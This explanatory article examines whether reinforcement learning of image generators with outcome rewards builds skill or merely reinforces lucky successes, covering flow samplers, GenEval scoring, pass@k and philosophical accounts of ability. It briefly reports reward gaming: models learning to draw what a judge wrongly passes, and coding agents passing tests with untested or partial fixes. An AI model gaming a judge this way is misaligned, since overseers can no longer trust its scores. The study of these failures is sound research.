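# Reinforcing accidental success in images, audio and other outputs with no inspectable process

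## How images and sound are generated, scored and rewarded

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Related models produce speech, music, video and robot movements. Developers first train these models on many existing examples. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model generates outputs, a program scores them, and training adjusts the network to produce outputs like the high-scoring ones more often. The model before reinforcement learning is called the base model.

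Developers train language models in the same way, but a language model often writes out its reasoning before it answers. A reader can search that text, called the trace, for the point where the answer went right or wrong. An image generator produces a finished picture with no trace, and the score, called an outcome reward, is based on the picture alone. A picture that came out right by luck gets the same score as one that came out right because the model handles such prompts reliably. Researchers disagree about whether a model trained this way learns a skill or only produces lucky results more often.

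### From a seed to a picture

Most current image generators are diffusion models or flow models, two closely related designs. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains that both start from a fixed process that gradually turns data into noise, then train a network to reverse it.

The flow version is simple enough to state in full. Take a picture x(0) from the training set and an array of random numbers x(1) of the same size. Choose a time t between 0 and 1 and blend the two:

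x(t) = (1 − t) · x(0) + t · x(1)

At t = 0 the blend is the clean picture, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The network receives the blend, the time and the caption, and must predict the velocity, x(1) − x(0), which is the direction from the picture to the noise. Many different pictures could have produced the same noisy blend, so the best available prediction is an average over them.

To generate a picture, the sampler (the program that runs the network) goes the other way. It draws an array of random noise, called the seed, gets a velocity from the network, moves a short distance towards the clean end, and repeats from the new position. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) used 40 steps for each picture of 512 by 512 pixels from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an openly available flow model used in much of the research in this area. The exact number matters little. *What Does RL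 Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) used 25 steps with the same model, and going up to 40 raised the share of correct images by only 0.02. The early steps settle the coarse structure and the later ones fill in detail, so the early steps presumably determine where each object goes in the scene.

The only random step in this procedure is the first draw of noise. Zhang and Liu write the picture as a function of the seed and the prompt, so the same pair always gives the same picture, and a new seed gives a new one. For a given prompt, the model's success rate is therefore the share of seeds that produce a correct picture. To compare the base model with the trained one, Bhatnagar gave both the same seeds, so that each comparison started from identical noise.

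### Why training adds noise

Many diffusion samplers, unlike the one just described, add a little fresh noise at every step. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) showed that every diffusion process has a deterministic counterpart with the same distribution of noisy pictures at each moment, although individual pictures follow different paths.

The choice matters for policy-gradient training, the family of reinforcement learning methods most common here. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, and a policy-gradient method raises the probability of actions that led to a high reward. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to denoising by treating it as a chain of decisions. At each step, the policy's input is the prompt, the timestep and the current noisy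 picture, and its action is the next, slightly cleaner picture. If the step includes random noise drawn from a bell curve, a simple formula gives the exact probability of each possible next picture.

A deterministic sampler offers no such formula. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, point out that the probabilities become expensive to compute, and that a method which learns from trying different things has too little variety to learn from. Their remedy is to add noise at each step and to correct the velocity so that the overall distribution of pictures stays the same:

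next x = x + [v + (σ² / 2t) · (x + (1 − t) · v)] · Δt + σ · √Δt · ε

Here v is the network's velocity, Δt is the (negative) change in time over the step, ε is a fresh draw of random numbers, and σ is the strength of the noise. The square root uses the size of Δt, ignoring its sign. Each step is now a draw from a bell curve, and the network sets the curve's centre while the experimenter sets its width. Training compares the rewards of a group of pictures generated for the same prompt and moves the centres towards the steps that produced the pictures with higher rewards.

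Training depends on how much noise is added while pictures are generated. Liu and colleagues controlled this with a single parameter. At 0.1 the reward rose slowly, at 0.7 it rose fast, and well beyond 1.0 the pictures were so poor that they received no reward and training failed. They also found that 10 steps per picture were enough during training, which made it more than four times faster, while the finished model still used 40 steps. After training, the extra noise is usually removed, so the seed and prompt again determine the picture, but training has changed which seeds lead to which pictures.

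Adding noise at each step is the common solution, but it isn't required. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) does group-based training with an unmodified deterministic sampler. *FlowSE-GRPO* (2026) extends the conversion to a noisy sampler beyond images, applying it to a flow model that cleans up recorded speech and adding noise only in a window of early steps.

Some generators work more like language models. X-Omni (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) represents a picture as a sequence of tokens, each one an entry in a codebook of 16,384. For each token, the network computes a probability for every entry and the sampler draws one, until the sequence is complete. A separate diffusion model, which training doesn't change, then turns the tokens into pixels. Because the sampler already draws every token at random from known probabilities, policy-gradient training can use it without converting it first. *Reinforcement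 Learning-driven Diffusion Models*, a survey by Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), also covers hybrids that begin with a fully masked sequence and fill in the tokens over several rounds.

Zhang and Liu point out that a token model can learn to spread its probability over more options where it is uncertain. A flow model's network doesn't control the width of the noise, so the model has no way to search more widely on a prompt where every attempt fails. Neither a token model's list of codebook entries nor a flow model's half-denoised image shows why the picture is laid out as it is.

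### How a judge turns a picture into pass or fail

A judge is the person or program that decides whether an output is correct. Bhatnagar separates it from the picker, which chooses one of several outputs for the same prompt. Someone who uses an image generator can run a picker but seldom has access to the judge.

The best-known automatic judge for pictures is *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023). It comes with 553 short prompts of six kinds: one object, two objects, a number of identical objects, an object in a given colour, two objects in a given position, and two objects each in its own colour. It relies on an object detector, a network that draws labelled boxes around the things it recognises in a picture. For a position prompt such as "a photo of a cup left of an umbrella", the program looks for a box labelled as a cup and one labelled as an umbrella. The centre of the cup's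 box must lie to the left of the centre of the umbrella's box by a minimum distance that depends on the size of the boxes. For colours, the program cuts out the object, paints the background grey, and has a second network choose among eleven colour names. The picture passes if every element of the prompt is there and fails otherwise.

Ghosh and colleagues compared these verdicts with human ones on 1,200 images. The program agreed with people 83% of the time, compared with 88% agreement between people. It recognizes only 80 classes of object, can count people but not the fingers on a hand, and does badly with clip art. *EPIC* (2026) calls the benchmark substantially saturated. When GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 of that system's images that GenEval had failed, it accepted 190.

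Even with the same detector, whether an image counts as correct depends on the scoring rule. GenEval's official rule generally accepts an image with at least the requested number of objects, so an image with two cups can pass when the prompt asks for one. Zhang and Liu require exactly the requested number. On the same images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the success rate is 0.64 under the official rule and 0.51 under the strict one.

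Black and colleagues rewarded pictures for small file sizes and for high scores from a program that predicts how people rate a picture's beauty. They also rewarded agreement between the prompt and a description of the picture by a vision-language model (a network that takes in images and answers in text). Liu and colleagues scored pictures that should contain writing by running a text reader on them and counting the characters that differed from the requested text. Geng and colleagues combined several such scores into one.

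### What an outcome reward leaves out

All these schemes compute the reward from the prompt and the finished picture. Black and colleagues set the reward to zero at every step but the last, and Liu and colleagues give each step of a path the same credit. If an early step put a cup in the wrong place and a later one happened to fix it, both steps count as good.

The reward need not be all-or-nothing, though. Flow-GRPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, uses a graded version of GenEval. Zhang and Liu worked out what it pays on position prompts, and how often the base model reaches each level:

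| Reward | What the detector finds | Share of base-model images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | both objects once, arranged as the prompt asks | 15.7% |
| 0.75 | both objects once, in another arrangement | 24.3% |
| 1/3 | one object missing or doubled | 38.3% |
| 0 or less | two or more counting errors | 21.7% |

Position affects only the step from 0.75 to 1, which has no intermediate levels. If no picture in a group has the cup on the left, the model can still learn from the group to draw a cup and an umbrella, but not where to put them.

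A reward of 1 gives little information about how the model produced the picture. It does not depend on what the model would have drawn from other seeds. It also does not show whether the word "left" influenced the layout, since the same seed might have put the cup on the left even if the prompt had been "a cup right of an umbrella". And it does not reflect anything the judge does not check, including whether the picture looks good.

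A partial remedy for this last problem is the KL penalty, a term in the training objective that penalizes the model for moving away from the base model's distribution. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.) In Flow-GRPO, both models receive the same noisy picture, and the penalty grows with the square of the difference between their velocities. A change that brings no reward only adds to the penalty, so training tends to preserve whatever the judge does not score. Liu and colleagues reached a GenEval score of 0.95 both with and without the penalty, up from 0.63. An automatic rating of image quality fell from 4.07 for the base model to 4.01 with the penalty and 2.77 without it. When they rewarded predicted human preference instead, leaving out the penalty did not reduce quality, but different seeds began to give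 nearly identical pictures.

The penalty has no view on luck. It holds back useful and useless changes alike, and a lucky picture still earns its full reward.

### Counting successes

The success rate, or pass@1, is the share of single samples that are correct. A model that always solves half of its prompts and never solves the others has a pass@1 of 0.5, and so does a model that has a 50% chance of solving each prompt. Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples for a prompt is correct, averaged over prompts, distinguishes the two. With five samples, the first model still scores 0.5, while the second scores 0.97.

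Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. Draw n samples for a prompt, with n at least as large as k, and count the m correct ones. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k samples that contain no correct one.

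Suppose a model draws four pictures and one is correct, so n = 4 and m = 1. For k = 2 there are C(4, 2) = 6 possible pairs, and C(3, 2) = 3 of them don't include the correct picture, so the estimate is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. Using the observed success rate of 1/4 to compute 1 − (3/4)² gives 0.44 instead. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased and gives estimates that are too low on average. For k = 1 the formula reduces to m/n, the ordinary success rate.

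Chen and colleagues also interpret pass@k as the result of drawing k samples and letting a picker with perfect knowledge choose the best. That makes it an upper limit for best-of-N, which means drawing N samples and keeping the one a real picker prefers. Zhang and Liu calculate that if none of 32 samples is correct, the true success rate could still be as high as 9%, at 95% confidence.

Suppose the base model draws "a cup left of an umbrella" correctly from one seed in fifty. Fifty samples would include a correct picture about 64% of the time, but a training group of 24, the size used for the released Flow-GRPO model, would include none about 62% of the time. When a correct picture does eventually appear, the judge passes it and the update makes the path that produced it more probable. The reward is the same whether the model has learned to draw this one picture from more of its seeds or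 has learned something about "left of" that would work equally well for a dog and a bicycle.

The example is close to a real one. In Zhang and Liu's experiment, the base model failed on this prompt with all of its first 32 seeds and succeeded with 4 of 128. After Flow-GRPO training, it succeeded with 32 of 32, although the prompt was not in the training set.

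## What makes a success an accident and what makes it a skill

A single correct picture is weak evidence of a model's skill. If a prompt asks for a cup to the left of an umbrella and the first seed gets it right, the model's success rate on that prompt could still be as low as 5%, at 95% confidence. If 32 seeds all gave correct pictures, the rate would be above 91% at the same confidence. But those pictures would all come from one wording of one prompt and be checked by one judge, and the model could have been lucky in the prompt, the wording or the judge.

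The most familiar accident is a lucky seed. The model gets the prompt right with only a few seeds, and someone happens to draw one of them. Drawing more seeds shows that most of them fail.

A judge can also pass an output that should fail. For example, the detector might label a blue smudge as an umbrella. Testing more seeds may not reveal the error, because an automatic judge can make the same mistake on every similar picture, but a different kind of judge might catch it.

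Finally, the prompt may happen to suit the model. A model that always puts the first-named object on the left would be right from every seed on "a cup left of an umbrella", and any competent judge would mark it correct. Its failure on "a cup right of an umbrella" would show that the earlier success was an accident. A prompt's wording can also suit a model. Bhatnagar notes that test prompts built on the templates used in training may favour the trained model.

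### A definition that can be measured

A success is accidental to the extent that it disappears when someone draws a new seed, asks for something else of the same kind, rewords the prompt or brings in a second judge. Skill is a high success rate over seeds that also holds over new prompts and wordings and under a second judge. As a number:

skill on a class of prompts = the average, over the prompts and wordings in the class, of the share of seeds whose picture passes both judges

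The class might be every prompt that asks for one object to the left of, right of, above or below another. The model should not have trained on any of these prompts.

Skill in this sense comes in degrees, with no natural threshold. A success rate of 0.9 would be poor for drawing one apple but excellent for drawing three objects in three colours. The measure is also strict, since a correct picture counts as a failure if either judge wrongly rejects it.

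A single average can't show which kind of accident produced a model's successes, so it helps to change one thing at a time. Suppose a model passes 90% of pictures on the prompts it practised, 85% on new objects, 60% when someone rewords the prompts, and 55% when a second judge must also agree. Its main weakness is the wording, since new objects and the second judge lower the pass rate much less.

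### Darts players and archers

Philosophers have long argued about when a success shows an ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) reserves the word "ability" for agents and their actions, and an image generator is probably not an agent. Still, Alfred Mele's distinction between simple and intentional ability is useful for anything that can make repeated attempts. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die had the simple ability to roll a six. Intentional ability requires some control over the result, and philosophers disagree about how much.

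In *Does Success Entail Ability?*, Boylan discusses a darts player, inspired by Kenny's *Human abilities and dynamic modalities* (1976), who struggles to hit the board at all and then hits the bull by a fluke. Afterwards, it sounds odd to deny that the player was able to hit the bull on that throw. Before the throw, though, "I can hit the bull" would have been a claim to control, which a fluke doesn't establish. Boylan concludes that success does not strictly entail ability, and explains the conflict between the two judgments by what is settled and what is still open when the claim is made.

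With a fixed prompt and seed, an image generator can produce only one picture, and if that picture is correct, the model "can" draw it in a trivial sense. Before the seed is chosen, the result is open, and the useful measure is how often the model succeeds across seeds. By the same measure, a dart player's fluke is an accident because the player would miss on nearly all other throws. *Ability, control, and chance* asks whether a machine that fires a dart once a minute, a case closer to the image generator, has the ability to hit the bull on its next throw. Whatever the answer, a machine that fires at random has a very low degree of skill on the definition used here.

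Boylan's second player never misses the board but regularly hits the wrong half when aiming for the top or bottom. This player is certain to hit one half or the other, yet can't be said to have the ability to hit the top or to hit the bottom. An image generator is similar if it always draws a cup beside an umbrella but places it on a random side. It is very good at "a cup and an umbrella", and it gets "a cup left of an umbrella" right half the time with no skill at placing objects. A success rate therefore needs a baseline, which is the success rate of a model whose output doesn't depend on the word being tested.

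Before reward training, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium is right on 16% of seeds for GenEval's position prompts. Zhang and Liu found that when the model draws both objects, once each, it arranges them as asked in 39% of pictures, but in only 21% when the prompt asks for left or right. On an even mix of left and right prompts, a model that ignored both words could reach 50% by always placing the objects side by side. The 21% is therefore no evidence that the words affect the layout, though it doesn't prove that they have no effect. Swapping "left" for "right" while keeping the seed would be a more direct test. For now, the 16% seems to reflect a middling skill at drawing two objects and mostly accidental success at placing them.

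Success rates also varied widely between prompts, which the average does not show. The base model failed on all 32 seeds for 31 of the 100 position prompts, and succeeded on between 9 and 16 seeds for another 18. This pattern could arise if the model tends to use a particular layout for certain pairs of objects, since that layout would match some prompts and not others.

Another difficulty is that a skilled performer can still succeed by luck. Ernest Sosa's *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007) calls an archer's shot accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it displays the archer's competence, and apt if it hits because of that competence. Suppose a skilled archer shoots well, a gust of wind blows the arrow off course, and a second gust blows it back. The shot is accurate and adroit, but it isn't apt. By the measured definition this archer is skilled, which seems right, but skill in that sense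 is a property of the archer or model and doesn't determine whether a particular success was luck. If a generator has a 95% success rate, any one of its correct pictures might still have come from two errors that cancelled out, and we couldn't tell from the finished picture.

The last hard case is a model that draws one memorised layout correctly on every seed. Whether this is a skill depends on how many different prompts the layout works for. Kittle, in *On General and Non-General Abilities*, points out that an ability can be general in the sense that it covers a wide range of circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats this as a spectrum and gives the example of a tennis player who can serve only in light wind, on a good court, with no distractions. A model that has memorised one picture of a cup and an umbrella has a similarly narrow ability. A model that always uses the same arrangement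 but fills it with whichever two objects the prompt names, on the sides it names, has a much broader one.

Zhang and Liu found something like the broader kind. After reward training, the pictures for a position prompt share what they call "one stereotyped layout", but the model also succeeds on prompts it was not trained on. That is a skill under the definition, though one with little variety. Some philosophers would require more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ellen Fridland holds that skilled agents adjust their plans flexibly as they act. Leaving that kind of control out of the definition is practical, because reliability and range are easier to measure from finished pictures.

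### When imitating a success teaches the wrong lesson

Reward training reinforces successes whether or not they were accidents. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) showed that this can go badly wrong. The agents it studied learn from a fixed record of past attempts. A program labels each attempt with the total reward it earned, and a network learns which actions usually occur in attempts with a given label. To get good behaviour, the user specifies a high reward, and the network imitates the attempts that earned it.

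In their gambling example, the agent makes one choice among three actions. One action always pays 1. The other two are gambles that lose money on average. Each action makes up a third of the record. Now the user asks for a reward of 1. The safe action earned it every time, and one of the gambles earned it half the time, so two thirds of the attempts labelled 1 are safe and one third are gambles. The network copies these proportions. That gamble pays −2.5 on average (it wins 1 half the time, so it must lose an average of 6 otherwise), and the agent's average reward is

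2/3 · 1 + 1/3 · (−2.5) ≈ −0.17

although it could have had 1 for certain. More data doesn't help, because among the attempts labelled 1 the gamble really did win every time. The losing gambles carry other labels.

Paster and colleagues also proved that, with unlimited data and a network that matches the record exactly, an agent trained by this kind of imitation always reaches a goal found in the record if and only if the environment responds to its actions the same way in successful attempts as in attempts generally. The gamble violates this condition. Their remedy, ESPER, groups attempts so that the grouping carries no information about the environment's luck, then labels each attempt with its group's average reward. In the gambling task, ESPER raised the average reward from −0.02 with ordinary imitation to 1.0. On the puzzle game 2048, where the maximum was also 1.0, it raised the average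 from 0.57 to 0.81.

The example depends on the agent learning once from a fixed record. If the agent instead repeatedly makes fresh attempts with its latest policy and imitates the ones that earned 1, half of the gambles drop out in each round and none of the safe choices do. The share of gambles falls from a third to a fifth, then to a ninth, and continues toward zero.

Reinforcement doesn't always favor the more reliable path. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between a 1% chance of a reward of 100 and a certain reward of 10. If the user asks for 100, the agent will gamble in every round, because only the gamble can earn that much, and it will average 1. A pass-or-fail score for pictures is less prone to this, since nothing scores higher than a pass and the paths that pass more often become more likely with each round.

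*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) identifies a second problem, which can arise without a gamble. Some methods label each attempt with the goal it reached, even if the agent was trying for another. This pools the actions from all tasks before picking out the useful ones, and in a small example with two tasks the new policies received about 13% less reward than the old ones. An image model that trains on each picture under its original prompt avoids this pooling. Eysenbach and colleagues show that when there is a single reward to maximise, the procedure becomes reward-weighted regression, which does come with a guarantee of improvement. In that method, a model trains on its own samples, each weighted by its reward.

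### Whether a seed is luck of this kind

A random number generator draws the seed, and the network has no influence on the draw. But the image generator receives the resulting noise before it does anything else, so everything it does can depend on that noise. This makes the seed different from the outcome of a gamble, where the gambler has to bet before the dice fall.

Zhang and Liu note that a flow model's noise distribution is fixed, but the network learns the map from noise to pictures. When training raises the probability of a rewarded path, it changes the velocities around that path so that nearby seeds lead to the same picture. In the extreme case, every seed leads to one of the successful pictures.

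Denoising meets the condition that Paster and colleagues identified. Each action is itself the next noisy picture, so the environment adds no randomness of its own. The noise that training adds at each step belongs to the policy. Yang and colleagues make the same distinction between a policy's own randomness, which it can control, and the environment's, which it can't. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, imitating the successful paths would therefore work from every seed that had some chance of success during training.

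The added noise helps meet the requirement that each seed have some chance of success, because a failing seed can then follow many paths instead of one. Actual training falls short of the ideal because the network has to generalize from a limited number of successes to all the seeds not used in training.

Still, training changes the outcome from a given seed. In Bhatnagar's seed-by-seed comparison on 398 prompts, training turned 51.7% of the failures into successes and 7.7% of the successes into failures, which a better draw of seeds can't explain.

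Some randomness remains outside the network's control. X-Omni passes its tokens to a separate diffusion model that training doesn't change, so a picture that comes out right only because of that model's noise is lucky in the same sense as the gambling example. A robot's success on an unpredictable surface can be lucky in the same way. Errors by an automatic judge are different, because the judge usually scores the same picture the same way, so a model can learn to reliably produce pictures that the judge gets wrong.

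### Are some seeds lucky for every prompt?

If some seeds were good for almost any prompt, a run of correct pictures might be due more to the choice of seeds than to the model. Bhatnagar tested this and found that the seed explained 0.2% of the variation in verdicts for the base model and 0.1% for the trained one. Chance could account for most or all of this, since by a rough calculation, 32 seeds with no real differences between them would explain up to about 0.2% across 398 prompts. Bhatnagar also picked the four seeds that did best on one set of prompts and tried them on another, where they produced correct pictures 43.1% of the time, against 41.0% for the other seeds.

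Earlier work seems to suggest the opposite. In *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, Li, Le and colleagues (2024) asked Stable Diffusion 2.1, an older model, for four objects of various kinds in various settings, making 480 pictures from each of five seeds. Pictures from the best seed were right 41.0% of the time and those from the worst 28.3%, a difference that would be very unlikely by chance. On new kinds of objects, the best seed reached 38.3% and the worst 17.5%.

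The two results are compatible. Even in the first of Li's tests, which covered a single task, the seed explains only about 1% of the variation in verdicts. Li and colleagues found that a seed tends to place objects in particular parts of the picture. A grid of four positions helps when the prompt asks for four objects, and a vertical arrangement helps with "on top of", so they chose the best seeds separately for each number and spatial relation. Bhatnagar's prompts mix eleven types, so these advantages would largely cancel out. A seed is lucky mostly because it suits a kind of prompt. Seeds may also have more general effects on appearance. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) found some that consistently gave greyscale pictures, large areas of sky or borders.

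Using the three best seeds for each number of objects raised accuracy only modestly, from 37.5% to 43.0% on prompts for two to six objects, and accuracy for two objects fell slightly. Li and colleagues then trained the model on its own pictures from the best seeds, to make the better layouts available from any seed. This raised accuracy to 48.5%, compared with 41.8% after training on pictures from random seeds. If a seed's success were pure chance, as in gambling, training on pictures from good seeds should not have helped with the others.

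### The objection that 2% to 98% is simply learning

One might object that these distinctions overcomplicate a simple matter. If training raises a model's success rate on a prompt from 2% of seeds to 98%, the model has acquired a skill, even if every early success was a fluke. People learn darts in much the same way, by repeating throws that happened to work.

Most of this is right. When the success rate rises from 2% to 98%, success hardly depends on the random seed, and the definition places no condition on how a skill began. Many philosophers think skills differ from other abilities because they require practice, and much of practice consists of making lucky successes repeatable. It would be strange to deny that a darts player is skilled just because their first bullseye was a fluke.

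However, the two percentages don't show what the skill covers. A model could reach 98% on one prompt by memorising one picture, which is a very narrow skill, or by learning to draw something that the judge mistakes for an umbrella, which is a skill at satisfying the judge. If the rate holds across new prompts, new wordings and a second judge, there is no reason left to deny that the model has the skill.

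This verdict also holds even though the base model could already produce correct pictures. The base model alone fails on 98% of seeds. Drawing 194 pictures for the prompt and choosing among them with a perfect picker would yield a correct picture 98% of the time, but that reliability would depend on the picker. The trained model succeeds without one. The base model's successes count only against the stronger claim that training taught the model to draw something it could not have drawn before.

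## What a visible reasoning trace would show, and what can stand in for it

A correct answer in text often comes with evidence of how the model reached it. One example is software agents, which are language models that read a code base, edit files and run tests until they have a patch for a reported bug. SWE-bench Verified, a common benchmark for them, accepts any patch that passes its tests, regardless of how the agent produced it. But the agent also leaves a trace in the form of a log of its actions.

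Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, examined the logs of 1,136 successful runs by eight models on 47 tasks. A program labelled each action as exploring, editing, testing or bookkeeping. For each task it merged several successful runs into a map of routes known to work, then scored each run against a map built from other runs. The score was higher for runs that followed a known route and moved in an orderly way from exploring to editing to testing. Runs below a fixed score counted as "lucky passes". There were 122 of them, or 10.7%, and Sahoo and colleagues sorted them by what had gone on:

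| What the agent did | Lucky passes |
|---|---|
| repeated similar attempts until one worked | 42 |
| made a partial fix that the tests did not catch | 41 |
| made a short fix and never tested it | 19 |
| took an unusual but valid route | 15 |
| searched at length without focus | 5 |

These are different kinds of accident, and some aren't accidents. The partial fixes are errors by the judge, since better tests would have exposed them. The repeated attempts look more like lucky seeds, although an agent that keeps trying until the tests pass may succeed quite reliably. The 15 unusual routes probably aren't luck, and excluding them lowers the share to 9.4%. "Lucky" here means disorderly, and the score does not measure whether the same agent would solve the same task again.

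Still, the logs contain information that the pass rate leaves out. The share of successful runs that were lucky passes ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.6 solved its task in 77% of runs, the third-best rate of the eight, but 19% of those successes were lucky.

In *ContextRL*, Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found similar cases during reward training. Their model writes out its reasoning before answering questions about pictures. In one pass through the training questions, it gave about 230,000 responses. Of these, 20,600 (8.9%) reached the right answer through reasoning that two larger models both rejected. By a rough calculation, that is 15% of the responses with a right answer. People checked 1,000 such responses and confirmed an error in 95.8%.

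In one example, a model had to count the horses in a picture. It correctly answered four, but it had missed a pale pony on the left and counted a pink horse, half hidden by a fence, that did not exist.

With a trace, a trainer can withhold the reward when flawed reasoning reaches a correct answer. When Lu and colleagues gave the judge a full worked solution instead of only the final answer, it caught 82% of flawed responses, up from 50%. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because they had collected the test cases from responses that a judge with the solution had already rejected. The trained model improved less, averaging 66.7 over eight benchmarks with the better-informed judge and 64.7 without it. In a separate test, they trained on correct answers, up to 30% of which had flawed reasoning. At 30%, the model lost 1.8 points on one mathematics benchmark and nothing on a benchmark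 of high-resolution pictures.

### Whether to believe a trace

The horse example also shows why a written trace is weaker evidence than it looks. The model may have reached four by counting a horse that wasn't there, which would make the answer lucky. Or it may have reached four some other way and then produced a list to match, in which case the invented horse played no part in the answer. The text would be the same either way. An agent's command log is stronger evidence, because readers don't have to trust the model's own account to see that it never ran the tests. But the log doesn't show why the agent chose one edit over another.

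One way to test whether written reasoning affects a model's answer is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If the output stays the same however the text is changed, the text doesn't explain it. Researchers developed this test for language models, and *The Plan, Not the Decoder* (Gonuguntla, 2026) applied it to an image generator that writes a plan before it draws.

Most image generators don't produce a written reasoning trace, so researchers have looked for substitutes. Each substitute raises the question of whether it helped produce the picture or only accompanies it.

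### Looking at a half-finished picture

A flow model can show its current best guess of the finished picture at any step, by following the network's velocity v from the noisy picture x(t) straight to the clean end:

preview = x(t) − t · v

Early previews are blurry because the velocity at that stage is an average over many possible pictures. But Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Keystone* that these previews often already show how many objects the picture will contain, which ones, and where.

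A preview can't diverge from the computation the way written reasoning can, because it is calculated from the same velocity the sampler uses to take its next step. But it contains less information. It can show that the cup is already on the wrong side of the umbrella, but not why.

Fan and colleagues tested when a picture's success is decided by running Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a sampler that adds noise at each of 10 steps. They followed one path up to a chosen step, made six copies, and gave each copy different noise at that step but identical noise afterwards. If some of the finished pictures passed GenEval and others failed, the noise at the chosen step had made the difference. Mixed results were far more common for the first two steps than for steps 4 to 7. With the usual deterministic sampler, the seed determines the outcome before the first step.

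To test how early the outcome can be predicted, Fan and colleagues took pairs of previews at step 8 of 40, one leading to a correct picture and the other to a wrong one, and measured how often a judge preferred the right preview. Guessing would give 50%. Their own judge answers narrow questions, such as whether there are exactly four bananas. ImageReward is a widely used model that predicts which pictures people will like.

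| Kind of prompt | Narrow questions, step 8 | ImageReward, step 8 | Narrow questions, finished picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| position | 87% | 57% | 97% |
| counting | 86% | 52% | 93% |
| colour | 62% | 52% | 68% |

For position and counting, the preview clearly contained the answer and ImageReward missed it. On colour, the judge did little better even on finished pictures, so the low figure at step 8 doesn't show that the model sets colours late.

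Bhatnagar also tried to use previews, with a general vision-language model judging them. Choosing the best of 16 candidates at step 8 and finishing only that one gave a correct picture for 51.5% of prompts, compared with 58.8% when the same model chose among finished pictures. Choosing at step 16 and finishing the best two eliminated the difference. A preview may seem uninformative only because the model judging it is unsuited to the task.

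### Giving each step its own credit

Training could use this kind of information too, because an outcome reward gives every step of a path the same credit. Hu, Zhang and colleagues call this a sparse-reward problem in *Towards Better Alignment* and argue that it makes the useful steps hard to learn.

A step that has no effect on the outcome turns up in good and bad pictures alike, so with equal credit the pushes for and against it roughly cancel over many samples. Equal credit therefore isn't wrong on average, but the model needs more samples to learn. The pushes don't cancel for anything that tends to go along with success. Hu and colleagues give the prompt "a bear washing dishes" as an example. Cartoons of this scene score better than photographs, because the pictures the model first learned from usually showed such scenes as cartoons. After ordinary reward training, the model drew only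 cartoons.

Hu and colleagues address this by completing a half-finished picture several times with different noise, then training on the best and worst results. The two share everything up to the branching point, usually including the style, so style usually can't account for the difference in reward. Training starts with the last steps and gradually extends to earlier ones. They report a better match to the prompts and more variety in the pictures than with the method of Black and colleagues.

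A model can learn from branching only if the branches end differently. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, changing the noise after the first few steps seldom changed whether the picture had the right objects in the right number. If the same holds for the older model that Hu and colleagues trained, late branches can separate a good bear from a bad one but can't do much about a missing sink. Early branches matter most for layout, but the copies share very little at that point.

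Other methods avoid finishing every branch by scoring the previews. This works only if the reward model can score previews accurately. One that does little better than guessing on early previews would assign credit almost at random. Fan and colleagues suggest that their judge could provide a better training signal, but in their experiments they use it only to choose among candidates.

Credit can also go to parts of the picture instead of steps. *ReSC-Flow-GRPO* (2026) does this using a gradient, which measures how the reward would change if each part of the picture changed slightly. GenEval relies on operations that have no usable gradient, so in one setting the method takes the gradient from ImageReward and PickScore, which both predict human preference. The credit then goes to the regions that affect those two models' scores. This may not help much with positions, since ImageReward picked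 the correct one of two finished pictures only 66% of the time on position prompts.

A simpler approach is to check the finished picture for the right objects and the right layout separately. Zhang and Liu did this for the 31 position prompts that the base model had failed with all of its first 32 seeds. Over 128 seeds per prompt, the base model drew both objects in 28% of pictures, but arranged them as asked in only 5% of those. It could draw a cup and an umbrella, but not reliably in the requested layout. After reward training, the layout was right in 98% of the pictures that had both objects.

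### Two models, one seed

When the base model and the trained model start from the same seed, any difference between their pictures comes from training. In Bhatnagar's comparison, about half of the seeds that failed with the base model succeeded after training. These may have been near misses, where the base picture was almost right and training made the last correction.

Bhatnagar found no sign of this. One judge scored the failed base pictures, and the other decided whether the trained model's picture from the same seed was correct. If near misses were easier to rescue, the rescued seeds should have had higher scores. The AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen rescued seed had a higher score than a randomly chosen unrescued one for the same prompt. It was 0.50, with a 95% interval from 0.47 to 0.52, so the score predicted rescue no better than chance.

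This is good evidence against the simple version of the guess but weaker evidence against subtler versions, because a judge's score crudely measures how close a picture came. For example, a cup slightly too far right might get the same low score as a cup on the opposite side of the scene.

A second experiment suggests why the base picture's score is uninformative. Bhatnagar's study was mainly about how many base-model pictures one trained-model picture is worth, but it also had one model begin a picture and the other finish it. This test used 33 prompts, chosen from a random set of 86 because training had raised their success rate by at least 30 percentage points.

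| Steps 1 to 8 | Steps 9 to 40 | Share of the gain from training that remained |
|---|---|---|
| trained model | base model | 89% |
| base model | trained model | 30% |

Half of the gain was already in place after 3.5 steps, when the blend was still 97% noise. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so some of the successes must be achievable with either an early change or a late one.

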